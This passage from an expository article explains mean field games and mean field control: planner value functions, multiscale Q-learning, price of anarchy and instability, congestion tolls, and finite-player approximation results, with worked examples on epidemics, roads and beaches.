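For the epidemic, we could find a player's best response by working backwards because we knew the path of infection rates in advance.

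In the cooperative problem, the policy determines the path, so we can't take the path as given. To decide what healthy people should do at time 48, we need to know how bad it is to be infected at time 49. That depends on the infection rate at time 49, and so on both the decision we are trying to make and what people in other states do. Guessing a path and working backwards from it would at best lead to a Nash equilibrium.

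Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2020) point out this difficulty in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, and note that one way around it is to treat the whole distribution as the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the resulting problem as a Markov decision process in which the state is μ_t and the action is a policy for the whole population. The decision maker is a planner who observes how many people are in each state and tells the people in each state what to do.

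Let h(a | s) be the probability of action a that the planner prescribes for people in state s. The average cost of the current step is

C(μ, h) = Σ μ(s) · h(a | s) · c(s, a, μ),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Let Φ(μ, h) be the distribution at the next step. The lowest average cost from time t onwards, v_t(μ), then satisfies

v_t(μ) = min { C(μ, h) + v_{t+1}(Φ(μ, h)) },

where the minimum runs over all prescriptions h. Working backwards is possible again, because μ and h together determine everything that the next step depends on.

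### The planner's epidemic

In the epidemic, a single number describes the distribution, the infected share y. Infected people should always socialise, as before, so the planner only has to choose q, the fraction of healthy people who socialise. The average cost of a step is y + 0.5·(1 − y)·(1 − q), and the next infected share is

0.7·y + 0.81·y·(1 − y)·q.

Nothing happens after time 50, so everybody socialises at that step and v_50(y) = y. At time 49, a healthy person who socialises saves 0.5 and risks an infection that costs 1, with probability 0.81·y. Socialising is better if y is below about 62%, and in that case

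v_49(y) = y + 0.7·y + 0.81·y·(1 − y) = 2.51·y − 0.81·y².

The derivative of this function, 2.51 − 1.62·y, is the cost to the population of one more infected person at time 49. The cost to that person is Δ_49 = 1.7 − 0.81·y. The difference is 0.81·(1 − y), the average number of people she infects at the next step, each of whom then incurs a cost of 1. So the planner's value function includes the externality without a separate correction.

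Now suppose that 40% of people are infected at time 48. If all healthy people distance, the infected share falls to 28%, and the average cost from time 48 onwards is

0.4 + 0.3 + v_49(0.28) = 1.34.

If all healthy people socialise, the share rises to 47.4%, and the average cost is 0.4 + v_49(0.474) = 1.41. Having only some of them socialise is also worse than having them all distance, so the planner tells them all to distance. A selfish healthy player would socialise whatever the others did, because her expected loss from socialising is 0.81 × 0.4 × Δ_49, which is at most 0.48, while distancing costs 0.5.

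Carmona and colleagues distinguish the planner's value from the individuals' values in their continuous-time model. They write V(t, x, μ) for the expected remaining cost of a player at x when everybody follows the socially optimal policy. The planner's value v(t, μ) is the average of V over the population. The policy minimises this average but does not minimise V at every position, so some players could usually do better by deviating.

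The drawback of this method is that there are many more distributions than states. Storing v_t on a grid where each share is a multiple of 1% takes 101 points for two states, 5,151 for three, about 4.6 million for five and about 4 trillion for ten. Carmona and Laurière describe a method that divides the set of distributions into a grid, as well as deep learning methods that avoid one.

When the starting distribution is known and there is no common noise, each policy leads to one predictable path. The planner can then minimise J(π; μ^π) directly over the 102 probabilities that make up a policy in the epidemic, without the whole function. She needs that function when there is common noise, because she can't predict the path.

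### Learning with a slow or fast population estimate

Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière keep the individual state in their method, which extends Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error. The program keeps a table Q(s, a) that estimates the total cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the extended method, it also keeps an estimate μ of the population's long-run distribution. It estimates μ from the states that one representative player visits, without observing the population.

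After each step, the program moves both estimates a little towards what it has just observed. In a simplified version without sampling noise, the updates are

μ ← μ + ρ_μ · (the distribution one step later if everyone follows the table − μ),

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ρ_Q · (the cost of this step + the discounted cost of the best next action − Q(s, a)).

The numbers ρ_μ and ρ_Q are learning rates, and Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière argue that their ratio determines which solution the program finds:

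- If μ changes much more slowly than Q, the table has time to settle on the best response to a nearly fixed population. The population estimate then drifts until it agrees with that response, which is a Nash equilibrium.
- If μ changes much faster than Q, the population estimate adjusts at once to every change in the table. The program then evaluates each policy together with the distribution that it produces, as in J(π; μ^π), and finds the social optimum.

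*Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method converges and tests it on a small example with two states, 0 and 1. At each step a player tries to stay in her state or switch, and succeeds with probability 0.99. Her penalty is five times the share of the population in state 0, plus 1 if she is in state 1 herself. Each step counts half as much as the one before.

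State 0 is like heating with coal, and state 1 is like heating with a cleaner fuel that costs 1 more. Everyone suffers from the smoke, whatever they burn. Coal is always cheaper for the individual, but each coal user adds 5 to the population's costs to save 1.

| | Nash equilibrium | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Action in state 0 (coal) | stay | move |
| Action in state 1 (clean fuel) | move | stay |
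| Long-run share in state 0 | 99% | 1% |
| Expected cost starting in state 0 | 9.91 | 1.09 |
| Expected cost starting in state 1 | 10.91 | 2.09 |

The program learned the values for the Nash equilibrium when it updated its population estimate slowly, and those for the social optimum when it updated the estimate quickly. Each result held for all four pairs of learning rates that the researchers tried.

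### Why speed alone does not give the optimum

The programs for the two solutions differed in more than their learning rates. In the simplified version above, if both estimates stop changing, the table is optimal against μ, and μ is the distribution that the table's policy produces. These are the two conditions for a Nash equilibrium, and they don't depend on the learning rates. In the coal example, burning coal is the best response to every distribution, so the estimates can only settle with 99% of people in state 0, however fast μ adjusts.

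To find the social optimum, the table's entries must be defined differently. Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière define a modified Q(s, a), in which the current step's cost and transition probabilities use the distribution that would arise if everyone took action a whenever they were in state s. Each entry therefore accounts for everyone changing together. In the coal example, suppose people with clean fuel keep it. If everyone with coal also keeps it, random failures eventually put half the population in each state, and the smoke cost is 2.5 per step. If everyone with coal switches, only 1% are in state 0 (coal), and the smoke cost is 0.05. The modified value for a coal user is 3.05 if she keeps coal and 1.09 if she switches.

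Each entry of this table needs its own distribution. The 2023 proof made this explicit, so Angiuli and colleagues presented separate algorithms for the two problems. The Nash equilibrium algorithm keeps a single estimate of the population distribution, while the social optimum algorithm keeps one for every state-action pair. The estimates must still update quickly to keep up with the changing policy.

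The theorems of Angiuli and colleagues require strong conditions. Whatever action a player takes, she must have some chance of reaching every state in one step, and the transition probabilities may depend only weakly on the distribution. The epidemic example fails the first condition, because a healthy person who distances cannot become infected. The proof also assumes that the learning process has a single resting point, which it approaches from any starting point. Angiuli and colleagues can prove this when the program chooses almost at random between good and bad actions, but an accurate answer requires the program to choose the best action nearly every time. They verify the assumption separately for the coal example.

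An and colleagues study constant learning rates. They prove that if neither rate is too large, the process converges close to the set of resting points whatever the ratio between the rates, with a remaining error proportional to ρ_Q. There are usually several resting points, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the process approaches. In an artificial system with two numbers, a slow population estimate led to one stable resting point and a fast estimate led to another. So the speed can affect which resting point the process reaches, but it can't turn a social optimum into a resting point if that optimum isn't a Nash equilibrium.

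*Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (2025) extends the approach to continuous states and actions. The program learns a policy separately from its estimate of future costs, so it has three learning speeds. To find a Nash equilibrium, it updates the cost estimate fastest, the policy more slowly, and the population estimate slowest. The convergence theorem again assumes unique stable resting points.

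For the social optimum, the 2023 theorem also requires a unique optimal policy that doesn't randomise. This excludes the two-road game, where the optimum is p = 1/2 and the trip takes an hour if everyone uses the same road. A method that adjusts probabilities directly works for this game. If the drivers repeatedly lower p by a small multiple of 2p − 1, they approach 1/2 from any starting point. If they ignore the delay they cause others and use p − 1 instead, they all end up on road B.

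## How far apart are the two solutions, and can incentives close the gap?

In the two-road game, selfish drivers all take road B and need an hour, while the best split takes 45 minutes on average. The usual measure of this waste is the price of anarchy, the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the cost of the social optimum. Here it is 1 / (3/4) = 4/3. If costs are positive, it is never below 1, because no equilibrium costs less than the optimum. Without road B, everybody would take A and also need an hour, so road B brings no benefit at equilibrium.

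The waste is greater when congestion sets in more suddenly. Suppose road B takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x. Selfish drivers still all take B and need an hour. At the social optimum, 79% take B and arrive in five and a half minutes, while the other 21% spend an hour on A. The average trip takes 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 3.5. The price of anarchy grows without limit as the power of x increases.

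A drawback of the ratio is that it falls when the same fixed cost is added to both solutions. If every driver first has to cover an hour of motorway, the costs are 2 and 1.75, and the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 8/7. The drivers behave as before and still waste 15 minutes each, so it often helps to look at the difference between the two costs as well.

### A crowd that chases its own average

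In *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (2018), Carmona, Graves and Tan computed the price of anarchy for linear-quadratic models, in which states change linearly and costs are quadratic. In a simple case, a player at position x chooses her velocity α and incurs a cost of ½(x − γz)² + ½α² per unit of time, where z is the crowd's average position and γ lies between 0 and 1. Each player therefore wants to be somewhat closer to zero than the average.

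Selfish and cooperative players correct their distance from the average in the same way, so the two solutions differ only in how the average moves. Its velocity is −η_t·z_t at the Nash equilibrium and −w_t·z_t at the social optimum, where

dη/dt = η² − (1 − γ) and dw/dt = w² − (1 − γ)²,

and both η and w are zero at the final time T. The equilibrium costs more than the optimum by

½ ∫ (η_t − w_t)² · z_t² dt,

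where z_t is the average position at equilibrium. If the average starts at zero, it stays there and nothing is lost, however spread out the crowd is.

When the end is far off, η is close to √(1 − γ) and w is close to 1 − γ. If everybody starts at position 10 and there is no random jitter, a long game has these costs:

| γ | Cost at equilibrium | Cost at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
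| 0 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 26.52 | 25.00 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 8.70 | 5.00 | 1.74 |
| 0.99 | 2.53 | 0.50 | 5.05 |

With γ = 0.99, each player wants to be 1% closer to zero than the average. Since they all want this, the average keeps moving toward zero and their target moves with it. Selfish players cover 10% of the remaining distance to zero per unit of time, whereas cooperative players cover 1%. As γ approaches 1, the loss goes to zero, but the optimal cost shrinks even faster, so the price of anarchy goes to infinity. At γ = 1, the two solutions coincide, as before.

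Carmona, Graves and Tan also found an exact condition for losing nothing. Their general model adds a drift b̄·z, by which the average position pushes every player outwards, and a weight q̄ on the term ½(x − γz)². If players affect each other only through their states, the price of anarchy is 1 exactly when

[ b̄·w_t − q̄·γ(1 − γ) ] · z_t = 0 at all times,

and a similar term in the final cost is also zero. The bracket describes what a player does to the others by moving outwards. She raises the average, which pushes them further out, but she also moves their target closer to where they are. If b̄ = 0 and z is not zero, the condition holds only when q̄ = 0, γ = 0 or γ = 1. If b̄ is positive, the two effects have to cancel at every moment, which happens only for special combinations of the model's numbers.

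Under some further conditions, the price of anarchy tends to 1 as the penalty on effort becomes very large, since players then make almost no effort. It tends to infinity as b̄ grows, because the optimal cost rises roughly in proportion to b̄ while the loss rises at least in proportion to b̄². The loss rises this fast because selfish players ignore how strongly they affect one another.

### When is an equilibrium efficient?

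*On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria* (Cardaliaguet and Rainer, 2018) studies the same question for a much wider class of costs. The players move in a space that wraps around, like a circle. In the main case, a player's cost is the sum of a movement cost and an interaction cost F(x, m), which depends on her position x and the crowd's density m. An equilibrium is efficient if its average cost equals that of the social optimum.

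Suppose that a few people, drawn evenly from the whole population, move to position x. Let e(x, m) be the rate at which this changes everyone else's average interaction cost:

e(x, m) = ∫ (δF/δm)(y, m, x) m(dy),

where δF/δm is the rate of change for somebody at y. This is the externality of being at x, measured relative to the population's average externality. Cardaliaguet and Rainer prove that an efficient equilibrium exists from every starting point exactly when e(x, m) is zero for all x and m, and the same holds for the final cost. Only differences between positions matter. If a player does the same harm wherever she goes, a planner has no reason to send her elsewhere. In the two-road game, a driver does no harm to others on A and harm of x on B, so the equilibrium is wasteful.

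An equivalent condition is that

F(x, m) = M(m) + (δM/δm)(m, x),

where M is the average of F over the population. The cost ½(x − z)² has this form. Its average is half the variance of the crowd's positions, and the derivative of that average is ½(x − z)² minus half the variance, so adding the two gives back the original cost. What players pay for movement does not enter the condition, which Cardaliaguet and Rainer found surprising.

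Most familiar interaction costs fail the test. If F depends only on m, as with smog that harms everyone equally, an efficient equilibrium exists from every starting condition only if F is constant. If F averages some function φ(x, y) over the positions y of the other players, an efficient equilibrium exists from every starting condition only if φ doesn't depend on y, which means the players don't interact.

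When the condition fails, the size of e still limits the loss. Let S be the integral of e² over time and space along the equilibrium. If there is no final cost, Cardaliaguet and Rainer's bounds have the form

S²/K ≤ loss ≤ K·√S,

where K is a large enough constant. The lower bound leaves a short initial period out of S. The upper bound also requires that M be convex. The bounds are far apart: if S falls by a factor of 100, the lower one falls by a factor of 10,000 and the upper one by a factor of 10. (In the crowd example with small γ, the externality is proportional to γ and the loss to γ², so the loss behaves like S itself.) K depends on the details of the model and the starting distribution, so these are not universal guarantees of the kind that researchers have proved for routing games.

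### Why a potential game can be wasteful

The equilibria of a potential game are the critical points of its potential, the function whose derivatives are the costs of the actions. It is tempting to conclude that selfish players minimise something sensible. They do minimise something in the two-road game, but it is not the average trip. The potential and the social cost are

Φ(x) = (1 − x) + ½x² and C(x) = (1 − x) + x².

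The derivative of Φ is x − 1, the cost of B minus the cost of A, so Φ is lowest at x = 1. C is lowest at x = 1/2. Φ is calculated as if the drivers on B had joined the road one after another and each had only the delay at the moment she joined, when in reality they all have the final delay.

Some potential games are efficient. For the two checkout queues, the potential ½x₁² + ½x₂² is half the average waiting cost, so both are lowest when the queues are equal. Carmona and colleagues mention an electric vehicle charging model that is also a potential game with a price of anarchy of 1.

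In general, however, we can't tell from the potential whether an equilibrium is efficient. Suppose exhaust fumes from road B cost every driver an extra 2x, whichever road they take. Nobody can avoid this cost by switching roads, so the potential is unchanged and they all still take B. But the average cost is now 1 + x + x², which is 3 at the equilibrium and reaches its minimum of 1 when nobody takes B.

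Cardaliaguet and Rainer reach a stronger conclusion for potential games in which F always averages to zero across the population, a convention they build into their derivatives. Such a game has an efficient equilibrium from every starting point only if F is zero everywhere. When F averages to zero, players compete for relative position, so one player's advantage is a disadvantage for others. A planner would tell everyone to save the effort of competing, but selfish players still work to get ahead.

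### The temptation to leave the optimum

The price of anarchy measures what the population loses at equilibrium, but not how hard it would be to keep people at the optimum. For that, Carmona and colleagues define the price of instability. It is the exploitability of the socially optimal policy π*, or what one player could save by abandoning it:

J(π*; μ^π*) − min J(π; μ^π*).

The gain from deviating alone from the cooperative solution is a difference in cost, not a ratio. In the two-road game it is 1/4, because a driver who always takes B lowers their cost from 3/4 to 1/2. If the drivers instead split permanently between the roads, each driver on A could save 1/2 by switching to B, and those on B could save nothing.

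The Nash equilibrium can be much worse than the cooperative solution even when a player would gain little by deviating from cooperation. Suppose each resident of a town loses 3(1 − x) days of work to flooding when a share x of residents help build a barrier, and helping takes 0.01 of a day. If everyone helps, each resident loses 0.01 of a day and could save that time by staying at home, so the price of instability is 0.01. In equilibrium, everyone stays at home and loses 3 days, so the price of anarchy is 3/0.01 = 300.

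For their continuous-time model, Carmona and colleagues prove a lower bound. Suppose a player at the optimum shifts her position slightly at time t and stays shifted. Let R_t be the expected rate at which this raises the costs of everyone else over the rest of the game. If the costs and the optimal policy are smooth enough, the price of instability is at least

(1/4K) · E ∫ |R_t|² dt,

where K depends on the model. At the optimum, a small change in policy has no first-order effect on the total cost, so whatever a player does to others is matched by an opposite effect on herself. If she changes her velocity by β_t in the direction that harms others, she gains the integral of R_t·β_t, less at most K times the integral of β_t². Choosing β_t = R_t/(2K) gives the bound. The optimum is therefore stable only if slight movements have no effect on others, as in the crowd with γ = 1, and Carmona and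 colleagues consider such cases untypical.

### A toll on road B

A toll on road B equivalent to 1/2 hour of travel makes the best split a Nash equilibrium. Travel time plus toll is now x + 1/2 hours on B and still 1 hour on A, so drivers are indifferent exactly when x = 1/2. At any other split, one road has a strictly lower total and attracts more drivers.

The average trip falls to 45 minutes, but each driver's time plus toll still adds up to 1. Drivers on A spend an hour driving, and those on B spend half an hour and pay the toll. Whoever collects the toll receives the entire gain, which is 1/4 per driver. If the collector refunds 1/4 to every driver, each driver's total falls to 3/4. The refund must not depend on the road, or it would change the incentive.

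Carmona and colleagues use the same idea for players who move continuously. They add to each player's cost the externality of her position minus the population's average externality. If the cooperative problem's equations have a unique solution and some technical conditions hold, the equilibrium of the modified game is the social optimum of the original one. The modified game is also a potential game, and this time the potential is the social cost, apart from the players' effort. On the two roads, this rule gives a toll of 1/4 on B and a subsidy of 1/4 on A. The difference between the roads is the same as before, but the tolls now fund the subsidies, and every driver's total cost is 3/4 without a separate refund.

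### Matching the value or the behaviour

The modified costs above make selfish players behave as they would at the social optimum. Carmona and colleagues also consider incentives that give players the same expected costs as at the social optimum, even if they behave differently. In the two-road game, a subsidy of 1/4 for every driver achieves this. Every driver still takes B and bears a cost of 3/4, but nobody's trip gets shorter and somebody has to fund the subsidy.

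For a game that unfolds over time, their modified cost reproduces a player's expected remaining cost at every time, at every position and for every distribution of the crowd, provided this expected cost is a smooth enough function. This is a stronger requirement than matching the overall average. One could match the average by removing all costs that depend on position and charging everyone a fixed amount at the end, but then nobody would move.

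At the social optimum, a player at x adjusts her velocity by E(x) for the others' sake, which costs her ½|E(x)|² more per unit of time than moving selfishly. In the modified game nobody makes this adjustment, so the designer charges each player ½|E(x)|² and credits her with what the others' adjustments would have been worth to her. Averaged over the population, the credits are twice the charges, so the designer pays a net subsidy. Matching the value of the social optimum in this way compensates players for an inefficient outcome but doesn't remove the inefficiency, as matching the optimal behaviour would.

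### From selfish to cooperative by degrees

A planner may not want to introduce the full charge overnight. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2026), in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and Back*, the journal version of the 2023 paper, compare the move towards the optimum to mechanism design, in which a designer changes a game's rules so that self-interested players produce a desired outcome. Their λ-interpolated games do this gradually. Each player minimises

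(1 − λ)·J(π; μ) + λ·J(π; μ^π),

where λ runs from 0 to 1, and at equilibrium μ must be the mean field that her policy produces when everybody uses it. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary game, and with λ = 1 it is the cooperative problem. The second term evaluates her policy as if the whole population adopted it. That is why it has an effect in an infinite population, where caring about the actual average does not. All players have the same mixed objective, unlike in a population where a fixed share defects.

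In the two-road game, a driver facing traffic x chooses p to minimise

(1 − p) + (1 − λ)·p·x + λ·p².

The derivative is −1 + (1 − λ)x + 2λp. Setting it to zero with p = x gives a share of x = 1/(1 + λ) on road B. A toll of λ/(1 + λ) on road B would produce the same share.

| λ | Share on B | Average trip | Equivalent toll (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60.0 min | 0 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 50.4 min | 0.20 |
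| 0.5 | 67% | 46.7 min | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 57% | 45.3 min | 0.43 |
| 1 | 50% | 45.0 min | 0.50 |

The first increases in λ remove most of the waste, with 89% gone by λ = 0.5. Carmona and colleagues prove that under Lasry–Lions monotonicity, raising λ never raises the average equilibrium cost, excluding toll payments, so a planner in such a game who can impose only part of the right charge should still do so.

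They also ask whether behaviour changes continuously as λ rises. It does if, for example, the interaction cost is the average of a convex, symmetric function of the displacement between players. The externality then equals the player's own interaction cost, so raising λ multiplies that cost by 1 + λ, as it does for the delay on road B. They don't establish that a continuous path exists when no condition guarantees a unique equilibrium for each λ.

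### What the designer has to know

To set a fixed toll of 1/2, the planner has to know the costs of both roads and work out the best split in advance. If she instead sets the toll equal to the current traffic x, she has to observe the traffic on B and know how fast delays rise with it, but she doesn't need to know what road A costs. If engineers shorten road A to 0.8 hours, for example, the best split becomes x = 0.4. Drivers reach it under the variable toll, since 2x = 0.8, but under the fixed toll only 30% take B.

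She also has to know how much the drivers value an hour. If they value it at €20, the right fixed toll is €10. But if she mistakenly believes they value it at €10, she charges €5 and 75% of them take B. When drivers value time differently, the game is no longer homogeneous and no single conversion from hours to euros is right for everyone.

In the epidemic, the designer also has to look ahead. In the earlier case, with 40% infected at time 48, the planner wants healthy people to distance, but selfish ones socialise. A healthy person who goes out becomes infected with probability 0.324. If the others distance, 72% of people are healthy at time 49, so each extra case then causes an average of 0.81 × 0.72 = 0.583 further infections, each with a loss of 1. The right charge for going out is therefore 0.324 × 0.583, or about 0.19. It raises a healthy person's expected loss from going out from 0.48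 to 0.67, so she prefers distancing, which has a loss of 0.5. To set this charge, the designer needs the infection rates now and at the next step, and earlier charges depend on the whole remaining path. The designer must also know who is healthy and who goes out.

Finally, the designer has to know whether the modified game has other equilibria. Paying the users of each messaging app for the benefit they bring to others doubles the payoff of both apps, so everybody using B is still an equilibrium. A flat subsidy of slightly more than 1 for using A works better, because it makes A the better choice however many people use it. Once everyone has moved to A, the designer can withdraw the subsidy, since nobody gains by going back to B alone.

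## Do the two solutions hold for a finite number of players?

The equilibria, optima and tolls in the earlier sections are for an infinite population, where no single player affects the distribution. In a real population of N players, each one changes it slightly. If they all use the equilibrium policy for the infinite population, we want to know how much one player could gain by abandoning it. We also want to know how close the average cost comes to the lowest that N players could achieve when they all use the infinite population's socially optimal policy instead.

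### A mean field equilibrium with N players

Guo and Laurière prove that a mean field equilibrium policy π̂ is nearly an equilibrium of a large finite game. For any ε > 0, if N is large enough and everybody uses π̂, no player can gain more than ε by switching to another policy. The theorem is for finitely many states, actions and time steps, and it assumes that

- the transition probabilities don't depend on the mean field,
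- costs vary continuously with the mean field, and
- the deviating player's new policy depends only on the time and her own state.

For the proof, let μ̂ be the equilibrium mean field, and let J^N(π) be the expected cost of a player who uses π in the N-player game while the others use π̂. The main task is to show that J^N(π) is close to J(π; μ̂):

1. Because the transitions don't depend on the mean field, the deviating player's own states are distributed exactly as in the mean field game. The other players' states and actions at time t are independent draws from μ̂_t.
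2. The empirical distribution therefore differs from μ̂_t by at most 1/N, for the deviating player's own weight, plus the random error among the others. That error vanishes by the law of large numbers.
3. Since costs are continuous, a small error in the distribution causes only a small error in the expected cost. For large N, J^N(π) and J(π; μ̂) differ by at most some small η.

The bound in step 2 is the same for every policy π, so one value of N works for all deviations at once. It follows that

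J^N(π̂) ≤ J(π̂; μ̂) + η ≤ J(π; μ̂) + η ≤ J^N(π) + 2η.

The middle inequality holds because π̂ is a best response to μ̂. Choosing η = ε/2 completes the proof.

Continuity of the payoff is essential. Suppose a café opens only if somebody comes. An evening there is worth 1 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, and an evening at home is worth 0.5. In an infinite population, everybody staying at home is an equilibrium, because one guest has no weight and the café would stay closed. With N people, one guest is enough to open it. She gains 0.5 by going, however large N is, because the payoff jumps as soon as the share of guests rises above zero.

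The restriction to policies based on a player's own state matters less. Under the theorem's other assumptions, the bound in step 2 also holds for a player who watches everybody else. The others don't react to her and stay close to a path she could have computed in advance, so she gains very little by watching them.

The assumption about transitions excludes the epidemic, where the risk of infection depends on how many people are ill. Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games*, prove a similar theorem that allows such transitions, again for deviations based on time and the player's own state.

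### A crowded beach

A special case of an example by Guo and Laurière shows how small the gain can be. It is in payoffs. N people each choose between two beaches. Beach 1 is worth 1 more than beach 0, and visitors to either beach lose twice the share of people who are on it. If a share x goes to beach 1,

- a visitor to beach 1 receives 1 − 2x,
- a visitor to beach 0 receives −2(1 − x).

In an infinite population, the payoffs are equal at x = 3/4, which is the only equilibrium. Everybody then receives −1/2.

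Now let N people each go to beach 1 with probability 3/4. Each person is part of the crowd that she meets. If she goes to beach 1, the expected share there is 3/4 + 1/(4N), and she expects −1/2 − 1/(2N). If she goes to beach 0, the expected share there is 1/4 + 3/(4N), and she expects −1/2 − 3/(2N). By randomising like everyone else she gets an average of −1/2 − 3/(4N), so her best deviation is always to go to beach 1. This gains her

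3/(4N) − 1/(2N) = 1/(4N).

With a hundred people, the gain is 0.0025.

The gain can shrink more slowly in other games. Here, random variation in the crowd averages out because payoffs are linear in x. Suppose instead that visitors to beach 1 also lose |x − 3/4|, perhaps because its staff planned for that share of guests. The equilibrium is still x = 3/4. But with N people, the actual share varies around 3/4, and the extra loss averages about 0.35/√N. A person who always goes to beach 0 now gains about 0.26/√N when N is large. With 10,000 people, the gain is about 0.0025, a hundred times the gain in the linear game.

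General results typically give a rate of 1/√N. Huang, Malhamé and Caines established this rate for a broad class of continuous-time games in the work that founded the field, according to *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026).

### Players with unusual starting points

Djete and Touzi point out that nearly all such theorems bound a player's gain averaged over the states in which she might start. This average can be small even if a few players in unusual states could gain a lot.

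Suppose a million people have an average wealth of €100,000, and each person's best policy depends on this average. Someone who starts with €100 billion raises the average by about €100,000. She has no reason to treat the average as fixed, so the mean field policy may be a poor choice for her. But if such fortunes are rare enough, they barely affect the expected gain of a randomly chosen person.

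Djete and Touzi bound the largest gain instead. In their (ε, δ)-Nash equilibrium, no player who starts within N^δ of the origin can gain more than ε by deviating. They prove that mean field equilibrium policies form such an equilibrium for large enough N, under continuity and growth conditions on the model. N^δ grows with N, so the guarantee eventually covers any given starting point.

The upper limit on δ depends on how strongly one distant player can affect the others. If the others respond to the average state, a player at distance N^δ shifts that average by about N^δ/N, which vanishes as N grows only if δ is less than 1. If each player's effect on the others is at most a constant divided by N, the guarantee covers every player, wherever they start.

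Djete and Touzi's main model has one period, and a deviating player may use everybody's starting state when she chooses her action. They also prove a continuous-time version of the theorem. They acknowledge that the theorem adds nothing when the set of states is bounded and closed, so it doesn't improve the result for the epidemic. It is useful for models of wealth or of positions on an unbounded line.

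### Do finite equilibria converge?

We can also start from the finite games, take an equilibrium for each N, and ask whether these equilibria approach a mean field equilibrium. On the two beaches they do. If all N people use the same probability p, neither beach is better when

p = 3/4 + 1/(4(N − 1)).

This is 1 for two people, 0.775 for eleven and 0.7525 for 101.

Doncel and colleagues prove a general result for policies that depend only on time and a player's own state. Suppose that for each N, every player uses such a policy, and the most a player can gain by switching to another one goes to zero as N grows. Then some subsequence of these policies converges to a mean field equilibrium. If there is only one mean field equilibrium, the whole sequence converges to it.

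The theorem does not imply that every mean field equilibrium is a limit of exact equilibria of the finite games. In the two-road game where drivers care only about the average trip, every x is a mean field equilibrium, but the exact equilibria of the finite games approach only x = 1/2.

Guo and Laurière concentrate on the other direction, from the mean field equilibrium to the finite game. This direction doesn't require finding an exact equilibrium of the finite game, and it justifies solving the mean field problem in practice. They note that researchers have studied the convergence of finite-game equilibria much more in continuous time than in discrete time.

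### Punishing a single deviator

Convergence can fail when players can react to the crowd. Doncel and colleagues show this with a prisoner's dilemma that unfolds over time. Each player is in state C (cooperate) or D (defect), and gets a chance to change her state about once per unit of time. If a share m_D of the population is in D, a player pays

- 1 + 2·m_D per unit of time in state C,
- 2·m_D per unit of time in state D.

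D is always cheaper by 1, so in the only mean field equilibrium everybody chooses D.

Now let N players all use this rule: choose C if everybody is in C, and otherwise choose D. Suppose everybody starts in C, and costs at time t have a weight of e^(−βt). If they all follow the rule, each pays 1 per unit of time, or 1/β in total. If one player defects, the others see it and switch to D as their turns come. The share in D then rises roughly like 1 − e^(−t), so the defector pays at least about

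2/(β(β + 1)).

This is more than 1/β whenever β is less than 1. The rule is therefore a Nash equilibrium for large N if players are patient enough. With β = 0.1, a player's cost is 10 if they cooperate and at least about 18.2 if they defect. In the mean field equilibrium, each player in a population that starts in C has a cost of about 19.1. The difference between 10 and 19.1 doesn't shrink as N grows, so neither the finite equilibria nor their costs converge to those of the mean field game.

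The average cost in this game is 1 + m_D, which is lowest when everybody cooperates. So these finite Nash equilibria match the social optimum of the infinite population, not its Nash equilibrium.

The rule cannot work in an infinite population, because one defector leaves the share of players in C at exactly 100% and nobody reacts. A more tolerant rule, under which players retaliate only once more than 1% have defected, already fails to deter a single defector among a hundred players. To deter one person in a large population of N players, the others have to respond fully to a change of 1/N in the share.

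That also makes the equilibrium fragile. Every player has to observe the exact distribution, and one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. If every player had even a small chance of ending up in D by mistake, a large population would almost never be entirely in C. The example shows that a convergence theorem must restrict how players react to the crowd, but it is weak evidence that large populations can sustain cooperation this way.

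The same contrast appears in repeated games. The folk theorem states, roughly, that patient players can sustain many outcomes by threatening to punish deviations. Anti-folk theorems show that this result can fail in large populations where nobody notices one player's deviation.

With a fixed final time, the threat in this example fails. Everybody defects at the last step whatever has happened, so no threat can enforce cooperation at the step before, and the same argument applies to every earlier step. Doncel and colleagues restore the threat by adding an action P, for "punish". Each player's cost per unit of time is 2 if everybody plays D and 3 if everybody plays P, but both are equilibria of the one-step game. Players can therefore cooperate for a while and then move to D, under the threat that any early defection sends everybody to P. With a long enough horizon, this is a Nash equilibrium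 of the finite game, and it has a lower cost than the mean field equilibria in which everybody always plays D or always plays P.

### Does a team lose by giving everyone the same policy?

Mean field control optimizes a single policy that the whole population adopts. A finite team might do better by assigning different policies to different members.

Let N drivers care only about the average trip on the two roads, C(x) = x² + 1 − x. If N is even and half the drivers have instructions to take road B, the average trip lasts 3/4 of an hour. If each driver tosses her own coin, x is 1/2 on average, but it varies from day to day with a variance of 1/(4N). Since C contains x², this variance adds directly to the expected cost:

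E[C(x)] = 3/4 + 1/(4N).

No other common probability does better. The loss looks like this:

| Number of drivers | Average trip with coin tosses | Loss per driver compared with an assigned split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 | 46.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 100 | 45.15 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 10,000 | just over 45 minutes | 0.09 seconds |

Added up over all drivers, the loss is always 15 minutes. It becomes negligible per driver, but not in total.

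Sanjari and colleagues give a similar example in which two agents start in the same place and want to end up in different places. They have the same information, so a common rule without randomness sends them to the same place. The best common randomised rule gives a total cost of 0.75, but assigning each agent her own destination reduces it to 0.5.

The loss arises because each player has to pick a single road. In the version with delivery firms, each firm can send exactly half of its vans along B. All firms then use the same policy, x is exactly 1/2, and nothing is lost. In *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time*, Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024) study teams with convex costs in which no member's actions affect another member's state. They prove that, under their conditions, even a finite team has an optimal policy that is the same for everybody. Intuitively,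 if members use different policies, replacing each policy with the average cannot raise a convex cost.

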